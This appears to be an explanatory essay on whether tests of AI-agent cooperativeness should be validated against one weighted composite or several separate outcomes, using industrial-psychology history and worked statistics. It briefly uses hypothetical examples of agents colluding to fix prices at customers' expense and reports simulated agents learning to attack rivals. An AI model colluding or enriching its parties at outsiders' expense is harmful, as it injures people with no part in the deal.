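# Composite versus Multiple Criteria for Judging AI Agent Cooperation

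## What is being predicted, and the four outcomes at stake

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that acts on someone's behalf, such as by ordering parts, negotiating a contract, or sharing a computing budget with other agents. People who use an agent want to know beforehand whether it will deal well with others. Researchers have built tests for this, many based on the games economists use to study bargaining and sharing. *CoopEval* (2026), for example, measures how much language models cooperate in social dilemmas, where each player gains by taking more but all of them lose if everyone does.

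A score from such a test is useful only to the extent that it predicts what the agent does later. Industrial psychologists have tested job applicants since the early twentieth century, and they have a standard method for checking how well a test predicts job performance. But doing well at a job usually means several things, and psychologists have never agreed on whether to add them into one score and check the test against the sum, or to check the test against each one separately. Anyone who tests AI agents faces the same choice, because an interaction can go well in one respect and badly in another.

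### How a validation study works

Suppose a bank wants a test for choosing tellers. A psychologist gives the test to every new teller, puts the scores in a drawer, waits a year, and then collects some record of how well each teller has done. The test is the *predictor*, the record is the *criterion*, and the correlation between them is the *validity coefficient*. It runs from −1 to +1. A value near +1 means that the tellers with high scores turned out best; near 0, the scores gave no useful guide; below 0, the high scorers did worse. With x for each test score, y for each later result and a bar for an average, the formula is:

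r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

For AI agents, the predictor is a cooperativeness score, and the criterion is an outcome of the same agents' later dealings with others. Here are five invented agents, with two outcomes a tester might record for each.

| Agent | Cooperation score | Joint gain | Evenness of the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 30 | 0.9 |
| B | 4 | 50 | 0.7 |
| C | 5 | 40 | 0.8 |
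| D | 6 | 70 | 0.7 |
| E | 8 | 60 | 0.9 |

The cooperation score correlates 0.78 with joint gain and exactly 0 with evenness. The test is therefore very good or worthless depending on which outcome the tester wants to predict, and that choice can't be derived from the correlations.

Five agents are far too few for a real study, but some real studies are not much larger. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) compares the general capability of eight language models with how well ten copies of each model worked together. The correlation was 0.16. With only eight models, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.6 to +0.8, so the correlation is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that capability fails to predict cooperation. The individual cases where a less capable model did better are more informative. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50% of the best possible result,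 while the more capable o3 reached only 17%.

A bigger sample would not fix a badly chosen criterion. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, points out that psychologists can check a predictor against a criterion but generally have no "ultimate" criterion against which to check the criterion itself. If the criterion is wrong, a test that predicts it accurately may do the employer little good. Dailey (1990), in *An Empirical Investigation of Criterion Development*, complains that researchers put great effort into devising a test and then choose the criterion haphazardly or for convenience. For a bargaining agent, the convenient criterion would be the number of deals closed, which an agent could maximize by giving in to every demand.

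### The grade average and the separate grades

A student's grade average is the stock example of the choice between one score and several. In Dailey's account, an American college converts letter grades to numbers (A is 4, B is 3, C is 2, D is 1), weights each by the course's credits, and combines them into an average. That average is a *composite criterion*, one score made by weighting and adding several outcomes. Someone who prefers *multiple criteria* looks instead at the grade in each course or subject, so an admissions test has one validity coefficient for chemistry, another for history, and so on.

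An average hides differences between the grades that go into it. If the courses carry equal credit, a student with an A in history and a D in chemistry has an average of 2.5, and so does a student with a B and a C. A chemistry department would want to know which student had the D. But a college with one scholarship to give needs some way of ranking the two, and a list of separate grades doesn't supply one. By the 1940s, psychologists were arguing over whether to combine measures or keep them separate.

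The choice of outcome to predict can change the results considerably. *Individual Differences in Course Choice Result in Underestimation of the Validity*, a study of college admissions, draws on more than 5 million grades from 167,816 students. Admissions test scores and high school grades together accounted for 30 to 40% less of the variation in college grade averages than of the variation in individual course grades. The difference arose from course choice, since two equally able students can end up with different averages if one picks harder courses. This is evidence against averages whose components differ from person to person, but not against all composites. The same problem can affect AI agents, because an agent free to choose its partners can build a good record from easy deals.

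### Four outcomes and how to compute them

Four outcomes cover most of what people seem to want from an agent that deals with others. A single sale can illustrate them. A printer won't sell an old press for less than 60, and a buyer would pay up to 100. Their agents settle on 90.

**Joint surplus** is the total gain to the parties compared with no deal. If uᵢ is what party i ends up with and dᵢ is what that party would have had without a deal, the joint surplus is Σ(uᵢ − dᵢ). The seller gains 30 and the buyer gains 10, so the joint surplus is 40. A price of 61 would also give 40, because the price only moves money between the two sides. If the talks collapse, the surplus is zero. The sum makes sense only when both sides' gains are in a common unit, which is easy with money but much harder when one party cares about delivery dates.

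**Fairness** is how evenly, or by what accepted standard, the parties divide the gain. The usual measure of unevenness is the *Gini coefficient*: take the difference between every pair of gains, average it, and divide by twice the average gain. For n parties with gains xᵢ,

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n · Σᵢ xᵢ)

and fairness is 1 − G. With two parties, G is simply the gap between the gains divided by twice their sum. For the press that is 20/80, or 0.25, so fairness is 0.75. A price of 80 would have made it 1.

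With n parties and no losses, fairness never falls below 1/n, so if the price were 100 and the seller took the whole gain, it would still be 0.5. Scores for a two-party deal and a ten-party deal are therefore on different scales, though multiplying G by n/(n − 1) corrects this. The formula doesn't work when a party loses. For example, gains of 30 and −20 give a fairness of −1.5. An even split also always scores highest, even though a party who did most of the work may have a good claim to more than half.

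**Dispute avoidance** is the share of dealings that do not end in deadlock, retaliation or a broken agreement. If an agent enters 200 dealings, and 12 end in deadlock, 6 in a broken agreement and 2 in retaliation, the rate is 1 − 20/200, or 0.90. The tester must judge which outcomes to count as disputes. If the buyer had valued the press at only 50, no price could have suited both sides, and walking away would have been the right result. Counting that as a deadlock would give agents a reason to make bad deals.

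**Outsider welfare** is the total gain or loss to people who are affected by the dealing but had no part in it. It equals Σ(vₖ − vₖ⁰), where vₖ is outsider k's payoff after the dealing and vₖ⁰ is what that payoff would have been without it. If the buyer runs the press at night and the noise lowers each of five neighbours' payoffs by 6, outsider welfare is −30, which cancels three quarters of the surplus. This is the hardest of the four outcomes to record, because somebody has to decide who the outsiders are and estimate what would have happened to them anyway.

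The effect on people outside the deal is also the most important outcome for a tester to remember. Suppose two sellers' agents collude to keep prices high. Each seller gains 50, and their customers lose 130 in total. The deal has a joint surplus of 100, a perfect fairness score of 1, and no disputes, even though it harms the public.

### The 2017 metrics and what they leave out

In AI research, the habit of reporting several social outcomes side by side goes back to Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. They trained simulated agents by trial and error to gather apples from a shared field. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare stays bare until the round ends. An agent can also hit another with a beam that removes it from play for 25 steps. For a single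 agent, total reward tells a researcher how training is going. For a group with partly conflicting interests, Perolat and colleagues argued, there is "no scalar metric that can adequately track the state of the system", and so they used four:

- Efficiency is the total reward of all agents divided by the length of the round.
- Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' total rewards.
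- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect rewards. A late average means that they left something growing.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play, not knocked out by the beam, at any moment.

The paper's results support keeping these outcomes separate. For roughly the first 900 rounds, the agents did well without much skill. Then they learned to harvest so fast that they destroyed the field, and at the low point they gathered less than half of what they had when moving at random. From about round 1,500, efficiency and sustainability recovered because the agents had learned to knock each other out, which left fewer of them harvesting. Peace fell steadily over the same period, so someone tracking only efficiency would have concluded that the group had solved its problem and missed the growing conflict.

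The metrics are still in use. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write programs to steer ten agents through games of this type. In one game, Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody sacrifices reward to clean a river. After each attempt, the model received either the average reward alone or the average reward and all four social metrics. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also received the metrics, efficiency rose from 1.79 to 2.75, equality from 0.13 to 0.54 and sustainability from 386 to 433. Gallego's explanation is that too few cleaners and too many can produce the same total reward, but too few leads to low sustainability and too many to low equality.

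The same line of work also shows that the Gini formula can give odd results in practice. One method in that comparison had an efficiency of 0.77 and an equality of −1.75. In a second paper, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), Gallego reports a run in which every agent cleaned and none ate. Equality was 1.00, the maximum, even though each agent lost about 287 points. The paper also measures the reward of the worst-off agent, which is much less likely to be high when every agent does badly.

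These metrics cover about half of what the four outcomes above include. Efficiency is close to joint surplus, but it measures total reward rather than the gain over having no dealings. Equality measures fairness only in the narrow sense of evenness. Peace is the closest to dispute avoidance, but it counts knock-outs, and the apple game has no negotiations or agreements that could fail. None of the metrics covers outsider welfare, because everyone the harvest affects is a player. Newer work can be narrower still. The analysis of social dilemmas in *OpenSocialJax* (2026) plots each model's average reward against the Gini coefficient, which covers two of the four outcomes.

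### Whether game scores predict anything yet

All of these are measured inside a game. Researchers have barely begun to test whether a cooperation score from a simplified setting predicts behaviour in a realistic one. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) let three leading models choose how to divide work and credits with other models in a simulated economy. They stress that changing the framing, or the role a model is asked to play, can alter its behaviour dramatically. They warn that their results may not carry over to new settings, and say that a necessary next step is to gather evidence on when such results do.

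Other papers leave the same gap open. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, offer test items for 28 tendencies, including cooperativeness. They checked whether one language model's labels for the items agreed with another's, and for cooperativeness 97% came within one step on a seven-step scale. This tests only the labels, and they leave predictive power to later research. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) describes its central pattern as untested in natural-language negotiation, which many agents will use to bargain. There is also reason to expect that tests will predict poorly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a firm whose agent will meet other firms' agents often has to test it against simulated ones, which may not behave like the real ones.

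Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) came closest to a proper validation study in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They scored 41 models on six economic games, then had teams of each model analyse data and write scientific reports on a shared budget, 17,388 runs in all. They graded the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness, and did not combine the three grades.

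Scoring the criteria separately was useful because the results for one game differed by criterion. In that game, ten players each choose an effort from 0 to 10, and everyone's reward depends on the lowest choice. With the other games and general ability held constant, models one standard deviation higher on effort wrote reports that scored 0.019 higher on accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, but 0.039 lower on quality and 0.096 lower on completeness. In a different game, in which players draw on a common pool, models that withdrew more did worse on all three criteria. Behavior in the games therefore does seem to predict something about the reports, though 41 models is a modest sample and Kumar and colleagues claim only an association. Their criteria apply only to the reports. They did not record how the agents divided a gain, how often dealings broke down, or what happened to anyone outside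 the team.

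## The case for one weighted composite

Kumar and colleagues gave each scientific report three grades and did not combine them. Many early industrial psychologists would have wanted a total. Herbert Toops, in *The Criterion* (1944), as quoted by Dailey, held that anyone making predictions needs "a unitary, general success score, or criterion score, for each person". Supporters of this view assumed they should combine their measures and argued only about how.

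Toops had a practical reason for wanting a single composite. Employers often give several tests at once and must decide how much each should count. They usually choose the weights that make the total correlate best with later success, which requires a single success score for each person. If a shop gives applicants an arithmetic test and a test of manners, for example, arithmetic might get most of the weight for predicting sales, while manners might get most of it for predicting complaints. The shop would then have two formulas and two rankings of the same applicants.

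This goes too far as a claim about prediction. The shop can fit one formula for sales and another for complaints without losing anything. If ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the two predictions, from ordinary regressions on the same tests and the same people, the prediction of the weighted sum w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ is w₁ŷ₁ + w₂ŷ₂. The shop can therefore choose the weights after fitting both formulas. But it has to choose them before it hires, because it has one vacancy and two rankings. Toops's argument is much stronger as a claim about choosing people.

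### The dollar criterion

A composite needs weights, and Hubert Brogden and Erwin Taylor proposed a source for them in *The Dollar Criterion* (1950). They thought a criterion should measure in money how much each worker adds to "the overall efficiency of the organization" (quoted in Dailey). Latham, Skarlicki and Whyte (2009), in *Utility Analysis*, summarize the reasoning: a business ultimately judges an employee's effectiveness by its finances, and money is a unit common to employees in most organizations.

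In this method, an analyst first lists everything in the job that adds to or reduces the employer's earnings. The analyst then prices one unit of each item, with help from the firm's cost accounts. Finally, the analyst multiplies each worker's quantities by the prices and adds the results. A worker's score is Σ pⱼqⱼ, where qⱼ is the quantity of item j and pⱼ is its price.

In this invented week at a bicycle repair shop, the value of a repair is what the customer pays minus the cost of parts.

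| Item | Value of each to the shop | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full service | +40 | 20 | 17 |
| Puncture repair | +8 | 30 | 25 |
| Repair redone for free | −30 | 6 | 1 |
| Part ruined | −15 | 4 | 1 |
| Hour of the foreman's help | −25 | 4 | 1 |
| **Total value** | | **700** | **810** |

Ben is worth 110 more a week than Ana. She does more repairs of both kinds, but her mistakes cost the shop 340 and his cost it 70. A manager who looked only at output would wrongly have picked Ana.

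If the shop measures performance in money, nobody has to judge how important mistakes are compared with output, because the accounts show what a mistake costs. A gain of 10 means the same thing whether it comes from an extra repair or from a part that Ana didn't ruin. The shop can also use the total to decide how much to spend on choosing mechanics. If a test reliably picked out people like Ben, the shop could pay up to 110 for each week such a person stayed.

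The prices are less certain than they look. The 30 for a redone repair covers only the labour. If one customer in ten leaves after a botched job, and a regular customer is worth 200, the true cost is 50 and Ben's lead grows to 210. Somebody has to guess that one-in-ten rate, but a defender of the composite can answer that the guess often doesn't change the decision. Here Ana comes out ahead only if a redone repair costs the shop less than 8, which is hard to believe.

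*"Cost-Benefit" Analysis Applied to Personnel/Human Resource Management Decisions* (Boudreau, 1990) makes the general point that imprecise information matters less if the decision would be the same across a wide range of values. One example is a computer system that costs $1 million over five years and corrects 18 wrong pay decisions a year, each worth $40,000, for a benefit of $3.6 million over that period. The system would break even at five corrections a year, so the estimate of 18 could be badly wrong without changing the decision.

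### When there is no price

Other parts of a job can't be priced even roughly. Ben may be patient with the apprentice, or may make the shop a miserable place to work. Bryant Nagle, in *Criterion Development* (1953), saw the many measures of success that can't be turned into money as a serious obstacle to the dollar criterion. Latham and colleagues report that psychologists eventually abandoned the criterion, partly because of unresolved problems like this. *Utility analysis*, which grew out of it, forecasts the financial return on programmes such as hiring tests and training, but few firms seem to use it when deciding on new policies.

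Nagle argued that people have to judge how relevant each element is to success in the job and set the weights accordingly. In a passage that Dailey quotes, Nagle calls expert judgement "the only defensible method of combining criteria". The main alternatives were statistical, such as giving the most weight to whatever the employer can measure most reliably. A bicycle shop's most reliable record might be the time each mechanic arrives, but that would be a poor guide to who repairs bicycles well. Gottfredson similarly concludes that choosing a criterion is ultimately a judgement about how highly the organization values different kinds of performance.

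A bookkeeper can check the prices in a composite against the accounts, but if the composite relies on judgements of relevance, another expert can simply disagree with them. The dollar criterion also depended on judgement, though, since Brogden and Taylor had to decide that the employer's finances were what counted.

### A choice combines the outcomes anyway

The best argument for a composite is that anyone who has to choose one candidate will end up combining the outcomes somehow, so declining to state weights only hides them. This argument doesn't depend on money. *The Criterion Domain*, a chapter in an open textbook, says that an employer needs some overall evaluation because it must either hire or reject each applicant. In Dailey's account, supporters of composites also object that people who keep their criteria separate still merge them in their heads before deciding, and often never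 tell anyone how. If so, an employer that has checked its test should also check the person who reads the results.

The same argument applies to an organization choosing which AI agent may negotiate for it. In a hospital group with two purchasing offices, for example, each office might try out two agents on 100 purchases apiece and then pick one without writing down any weights.

| Office | Agent | Joint surplus | Disputes | Choice |
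|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | P | 52,000 | 10 | |
| First | Q | 48,000 | 4 | chosen |
| Second | R | 33,000 | 15 | chosen |
| Second | S | 30,000 | 5 | |

The first office gave up 4,000 of surplus to avoid six disputes. It therefore acted as if avoiding a dispute were worth at least 667, on top of the surplus lost when a deal fails. (Disputes cause other losses, such as legal fees and suppliers who won't deal with the hospitals again.) The second office could have avoided ten disputes for 3,000 and chose not to, so it acted as if avoiding each one were worth no more than 300.

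Q and R together produce a surplus of 81,000 with 19 disputes, while P and S would have produced 82,000 with 15. Although each choice looks reasonable separately, the combination is a mistake unless disputes cost the first office more than twice as much as the second. The hospital group would have avoided this combination by applying the same price per dispute in both offices, whatever that price was.

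Another, more modest argument for a single score is that it is convenient. In *Development and Use of Performance Composite Scores in Dispatch Teams*, Bearden, Hein and Littlepage (2019) defend using one for student teams running a simulated flight dispatch centre. They had six measures, including flights dispatched, breaches of airline policy, total delay and passengers who missed connections. They argue that people find it difficult to take in that many figures at once, while a single number lets them compare teams quickly and shows a team whether its efforts are working. The same argument applies to AI agents, since comparing a dozen of them on four outcomes involves 48 figures.

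However, the decision argument shows only that a choice requires some rule for combining outcomes, and that rule doesn't have to be a weighted sum. The hospital group could reject any agent with more than eight disputes per 100 purchases and then choose the remaining agent with the highest surplus. Nagle's list of methods included such cutoffs, and Dailey notes that people who keep criteria separate often use them when they have to decide. A cutoff can be stated as openly as a set of weights, so it also answers the complaint about secrecy. If one agent does better on every outcome, nobody needs weights or cutoffs. The argument is still a good reason to write the rule down before looking at the candidates.

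### One ledger and several parties

Brogden and Taylor could add everything up because an employer has one set of accounts, where a ruined part counts as a loss and a finished repair as a gain. An interaction between agents involves at least two sets of accounts, and the people outside it have their own.

In the sale of the printing press, the joint surplus is the same at a price of 90 as at 61. But if the seller's firm applied the dollar criterion to its own agent, the agent would score 30 at the higher price and 1 at the lower, so the firm would be selecting for hard bargaining. The neighbours' loss of 30 from the noise would not appear in either firm's accounts.

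The two colluding sellers are a worse case. Their deal is worth +50 to one seller, +100 to both together, and −30 once the customers' loss of 130 is included. All three sums are correct and in money, so a common unit doesn't settle whose gains and losses to count.

The dollar criterion can still be useful for AI agents, since an organization may well want to know which agent will earn it the most, and its own accounts are the right place to find out. But a study using that criterion would test whether a cooperation score predicts profit for the agent's owner. An agent can be very profitable for its owner *because* it treats everyone else badly, in which case the validity coefficient could be negative even if the test measures cooperation perfectly.

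A single tally of gains and losses is a simplification even for employers. Boudreau tells managers to begin by listing everyone who cares about a decision or is affected by it, including employees, their co-workers and possibly customers and suppliers. Yet the method measures the payoff to the organization. In a worked case about giving 1,000 machine operators maintenance skills, the operators' own reaction is recorded only as "positive" or "negative", next to figures for product quality and production speed. Some psychologists wanted to look beyond the firm. *Seven Societal Criteria of Organizational Success* (1967) calls management success an "elusive concept" and judges organizations by several standards drawn from society.

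### Exchange rates in place of prices

Defenders of the composite can fairly reply that a weighted sum doesn't need market prices. It needs only agreed exchange rates, such as "we would give up 500 of surplus to avoid one dispute", and people can agree on these even for things that nobody buys or sells.

The US Army has done this on a large scale. It doesn't sell what its soldiers produce, so it had no accounts it could use to price their work. Project A, its research programme on selecting recruits, had divided performance in entry-level jobs into five components: technical skill in the particular job, general soldiering, effort and leadership, personal discipline, and fitness and bearing. In *Weighting Criterion Components to Develop Composite Measures of Job Performance*, Sadacca, Campbell and colleagues (1989) asked about 700 officers and noncommissioned officers how much each component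 should count in 20 Army occupations. The judges estimated the weights directly in one method and made paired comparisons in the other, from which the researchers calculated the weights.

The judges ranked technical skill first in 13 of the 20 occupations, effort and leadership first in 6, and fitness and bearing last in all 20. The average weights were generally very stable, with reliabilities above 0.80 on a scale where 1 means no random error. The comparison method did slightly better than direct estimation. Officers and noncommissioned officers broadly agreed but sometimes differed in emphasis. Sadacca and colleagues concluded that the Army now had a defensible way to combine the components and could check its entrance test against overall performance.

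This is good evidence that a composite can be built without prices. It is weaker evidence of consensus, because an average over many people can be stable even when the individuals disagree. With about 35 judges per occupation, the average can reach a reliability of 0.80 by the standard formula even if any two judges' weights correlate only about 0.10.

The Army's judges also all worked for the organization whose goals the composite was supposed to serve, and none of them stood to gain money from a higher weight on discipline. In a deal, the buyer, the seller and the people living next door have no shared employer, and each would benefit from a different rate. The reply therefore covers how to add the outcomes once people have agreed on the rates, but not who has to agree.

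It also leaves open whether gains elsewhere should be able to offset every loss. Adding scores assumes they can, but Bearden and colleagues warn that this isn't always so in practice. In their dispatch centre, they turned the number of policy violations into a grade, with 4.0 for no violations, and gave that grade the most weight because safety came first. Grading this way lets the score fall faster at some points than at others as violations increase. But if evaluators then add the grades, a team that breaks the safety rules can still make up the lost points by moving more cargo.

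The score of the colluding sellers' deal depends on the rate at which the customers' losses are weighed against the sellers' gains. At a rate of 0.7, the deal scores 100 − (0.7 × 130) = 9, and the composite rewards the agents for making it. The score is negative only when the rate is above 0.77, and the two sellers would easily agree on a lower rate.

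## The case for testing each outcome separately

A tester who can't decide how much weight to give the customers' losses can still record them separately and check the cooperation score against them. Psychologists were recommending this eighteen years before Toops called for a single success score. In *Procedures in employment psychology*, a manual for firms that wanted to test job applicants, Bingham and Freyd (1926) accepted averaging several criteria, provided the investigator adjusted them so that none got undue weight. But they considered it "the better procedure" to correlate the test with each criterion independently, because a test may predict one kind of accomplishment and not another.

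Their manual describes a study by Snow, who wanted tests that would keep accident-prone drivers out of taxis. Snow sorted the accidents by cause. Some drivers were reckless and had been speeding or running through lights. Others were careless and had driven a car with faulty steering because they hadn't checked it. A third group failed to brake when another car suddenly swung round a corner, which Snow put down to emotional instability. A count of accidents adds all of these together. A test of quick reactions might predict the failures to brake very well but be unrelated to speeding, and it would then predict the total only moderately well.

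### Ghiselli's three complications

In *Dimensional Problems of Criteria*, Ghiselli (1956) argued that correlating a test with a single criterion isn't enough, because a single figure hides three ways in which performance can vary.

*Static dimensionality* means that measures taken at the same time may not depend on the same general factor, a common source of variation that makes them rise and fall together. According to Dailey, Ghiselli believed that even the simplest tasks have no such factor. This is a factual claim, so it needs data from each new field.

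*Dynamic dimensionality* means that performance changes over time. Suppose one purchasing agent squeezes its suppliers and gains 100 a month for three months, then 20 a month for the next three because the suppliers have stopped offering good terms. Another agent gains 60 every month. After six months, both have gained 360. A tester who stopped collecting data after three months would strongly prefer the first agent, but a firm planning for next year should prefer the second.

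Ghiselli also pointed out that two people can be equally good for different reasons. Inn, Hulin and Tucker (1972), in *Three Sources of Criterion Variance*, illustrate this with two shop clerks. One sells so forcefully that she is always profitable, while the other is so polite that customers buy things elsewhere in the store. Separate criteria help only if one of them distinguishes the two clerks. If the shop records only takings, a test of persuasiveness will predict the success of forceful clerks but not polite ones, and a correlation across all clerks will hide this difference.

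Inn and colleagues looked for all three complications at once in the records of 184 employees who took telephone bookings for an American airline. The records included 11 monthly measures of each person's work, such as revenue, calls answered and lateness, for five months in a row. They found evidence of all three complications but did not claim that the particular results would hold elsewhere, since few employers had records that good. Firms that run AI agents could fairly easily build a similar table of agents, outcomes and months from their logs, but the logs would mostly not record effects on outsiders.

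### What a sum leaves out

The psychologist Raymond Cattell put the objection to composites more bluntly in 1957, in a remark that Dailey quotes. He said that ten men and two bottles of beer don't add up to the same total as two men and ten bottles. This is less decisive than it sounds, because it makes sense to add men and bottles by weight if they all have to go up in a lift. Defenders of the composite can say their exchange rates do the same thing. But a host who knows only the total weight can't work out how many people are coming, and so how many chairs to put out.

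Composites can also begin with a vague idea of success. In *Criterion Measurement and Personnel Judgments*, Guion (1961) described how psychologists arrive at a criterion. They notice a problem, form a "fuzzy concept" of ultimate success, and then have to find data. A researcher who starts with a fuzzy concept of cooperativeness could easily assume that it is one thing and that whatever data they find measure it.

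Guion later made an exception for outcomes that correlate highly, because their sum measures much the same behaviour. In Dailey's study of 157 bank tellers, for example, cash surpluses and cash shortages correlated 0.94, so adding them would lose very little information, but neither correlated meaningfully with supervisors' ratings of how well the tellers gave change.

Marvin Dunnette took the argument further in 1963. According to Inn and colleagues' summary, he accepted a weighted sum of highly correlated measures, though he saw little need for the weights in that case. He thought the reason for adding measures gets weaker as their correlations fall, and that a sum of unrelated measures is a "distilled essence" that doesn't represent any particular kind of performance. He therefore wanted researchers to report how several predictors relate to several criteria, and to stop looking for one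 variable to call performance.

This assumes that a criterion should measure only one kind of conduct. A shop's profit reflects many kinds, and the owner still needs to know it. Dunnette's argument is much stronger against using the total to learn what an agent is like, because very different records can produce the same total. This happens with these two invented AI agents, each negotiating deals between a stronger party and a weaker one.

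| Average per deal | Agent J | Agent K |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger party's gain | 90 | 30 |
| Weaker party's gain | 10 | 30 |
| Joint surplus | 100 | 60 |
| Fairness | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| **Surplus + (100 × fairness)** | **160** | **160** |

The composite gives J and K the same score. That may be right for someone who accepts the exchange rate, but the weaker party gets three times as much from K as from J, which anyone who expects to be the weaker party would want to know.

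The validity coefficient loses information in the same way. Put each outcome in standard units, so that all have the same spread. Let wⱼ be the weight on outcome j, rⱼ the test's correlation with that outcome, and ρⱼₖ the correlation between outcomes j and k. The test's correlation with the composite is then:

r = Σⱼ wⱼrⱼ / √(Σⱼ Σₖ wⱼwₖρⱼₖ)

When the four outcomes are unrelated and equally weighted, a test's correlation with the composite is half the sum of its correlations with the individual outcomes. The three invented tests below all have the same correlation with the composite.

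| Test | Joint surplus | Fairness | Dispute avoidance | Outsider welfare | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0.40** |
| Broad | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | **0.40** |
| Mixed | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.40 | **0.40** |

The narrow test predicts surplus very well but doesn't predict the other three outcomes. The broad test weakly predicts all four. The mixed test is dangerous, because a firm that used it would tend to choose agents that enrich the parties at other people's expense, as the colluding sellers' agents did. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), teaching material from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, mentions that an employer's predictor may likewise improve outcomes in one part of an organization and do harm in another.

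Anyone who has the four coefficients and the correlations among the outcomes can use the formula to calculate the composite's coefficient for any weights, but nobody can recover the four coefficients from the composite's 0.40. People who disagree about the weights can therefore all use a study that reports the outcomes separately, while a study that reports only a composite is useful mainly to those who share its weights. This is the best argument for separate testing, and it holds even if the outcomes are fairly closely related.

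Inn and colleagues object that a table of separate correlations is "relatively useless" for making decisions. They compare Dunnette's position to preferring expert judgement over formulas, but an employer can still apply weights or cutoffs to the table.

### The price of four tests

Separate testing has a statistical cost, and it is a serious one when there are few agents to test. Researchers usually call a correlation significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least that far from zero no more than one time in twenty. With n agents, they check this by calculating

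t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

and comparing it with a standard table. For 20 agents, r has to reach about 0.44 in either direction.

Suppose that a cooperation score predicts nothing, and a tester checks it against four unrelated outcomes. Each check has a 5% chance of a false positive, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of checks. Each outcome then has to pass at the 1.25% level, which raises the required correlation for 20 agents from 0.44 to about 0.55. The tester would need about 31 agents to return it to 0.44.

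A higher threshold makes the tester miss more real relationships. If the true correlation is 0.40, a study of 20 agents has about a 41% chance of finding a correlation above 0.44, but only about a 22% chance of finding one above 0.55. Any correlation that passes the higher threshold will also overstate the true one, since it must be at least 0.55.

If 20 agents produced exactly the figures in the table of three tests, the narrow and mixed tests' coefficients for surplus would meet even the corrected significance threshold. But the mixed test's coefficient of −0.40 for outsider welfare would not meet even the uncorrected threshold. A tester who reported only significant results would therefore omit the most important number in the table.

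Adding the outcomes together is a good way to detect a slight tendency that affects all of them, so the composite works better for the broad test. With 41 agents, the number of models Kumar and colleagues scored, a coefficient must reach about 0.31 to pass with a single composite and 0.39 with each of four separate outcomes. The broad test's coefficient of 0.40 with the composite would pass, but its coefficients of 0.20 with the four outcomes would all fail.

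Bingham and Freyd noticed that a test is more likely to correlate highly with at least one criterion when the criteria aren't closely related. They seem to have considered this an advantage, but it applies to accidental correlations as well as real ones. If the four outcomes always moved together, testing all four would be the same as testing one, and the false-positive rate would stay at 5%. The risk of a false positive is therefore greatest when the outcomes are unrelated, which is also when the case for testing them separately is strongest.

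It is also hard to know where to stop separating outcomes. Dispute avoidance is itself a small composite of deadlocks, broken agreements and retaliation, much as Snow's accident record combined different kinds of bad driving. Splitting it into three gives six outcomes, with a 26% chance of at least one false positive without correction and a bar of about 0.57 with correction. A tester with six games and four outcomes has 24 coefficients. If they were all independent and none of the games predicted anything, the chance of at least one false positive would be 71%.

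These figures assume that the 20 agents are independent cases, which they probably aren't. Models from one family, such as successive versions from the same developer, often share much of their training. If the agents come in families of m, and members of a family correlate ρₓ on the test score and ρᵧ on the outcome, then n agents carry roughly as much information about the correlation as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρₓρᵧ]

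independent ones. For 20 agents in five families of four, with both correlations at 0.7, that is about eight. The bar rises to 0.71 for one outcome and 0.82 for four. The tester can't escape this by running each agent another thousand times, which only makes that agent's own figures more precise. Giving one model 20 different sets of instructions doesn't produce 20 independent agents either. A composite suffers from the same problem, but it starts from a lower bar.

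### Working with few agents

A tester can partly avoid this problem by naming the outcomes in advance. If the main claim is that a game predicts dispute avoidance, and the tester writes this down before seeing any results, that one correlation has to reach only 0.44. The tester can report the other three as leads for later studies. Bingham and Freyd similarly suggested that anyone using several criteria separately should list the abilities each one requires before constructing the tests.

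The tester can also put all four outcomes in order and check each at the 5% level, stopping at the first failure. This keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%, because any false positive requires passing the earliest outcome that the score doesn't predict. But the order matters a great deal, since the tester may never reach outsider welfare if it comes last.

The need for a correction also depends on the claim. A tester who would announce success if *any* of the four correlations passed has to correct for having four chances. A tester who claims that the score predicts *all* four outcomes doesn't, because every correlation has to pass at 0.44. This is a demanding standard for 20 agents, but it may be the right one for a test that a developer wants to advertise as a general measure of cooperation.

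Another reply is to report intervals instead of using a pass mark. The usual method converts r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), and converts back. Suppose that 20 agents give a correlation of 0.50 with joint surplus and 0.10 with fairness. The 95% intervals are 0.07 to 0.77 for surplus and −0.36 to 0.52 for fairness. By the pass mark, the test predicts surplus but not fairness. That conclusion is far too strong, because the intervals overlap over most of their length. If the two outcomes are unrelated and the test predicts them equally well, a gap at least this large between the correlations would occur about one time in five.

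Intervals are less misleading than a list of passes and failures, and they would have shown the mixed test's −0.40, but they don't add any information. Four independent 95% intervals will all contain their true values only about 81% of the time. Widening them to correct for this would make the interval for surplus run from −0.06 to 0.82.

The most ambitious reply is to estimate all the outcomes in one model. Psychologists have been moving in this direction too. *Interpreting validity evidence*, part of a debate about hiring tests, recommends looking at several aspects of job performance, not just its overall level, and discusses "multivariate" estimates of validity, which cover several outcomes at once.

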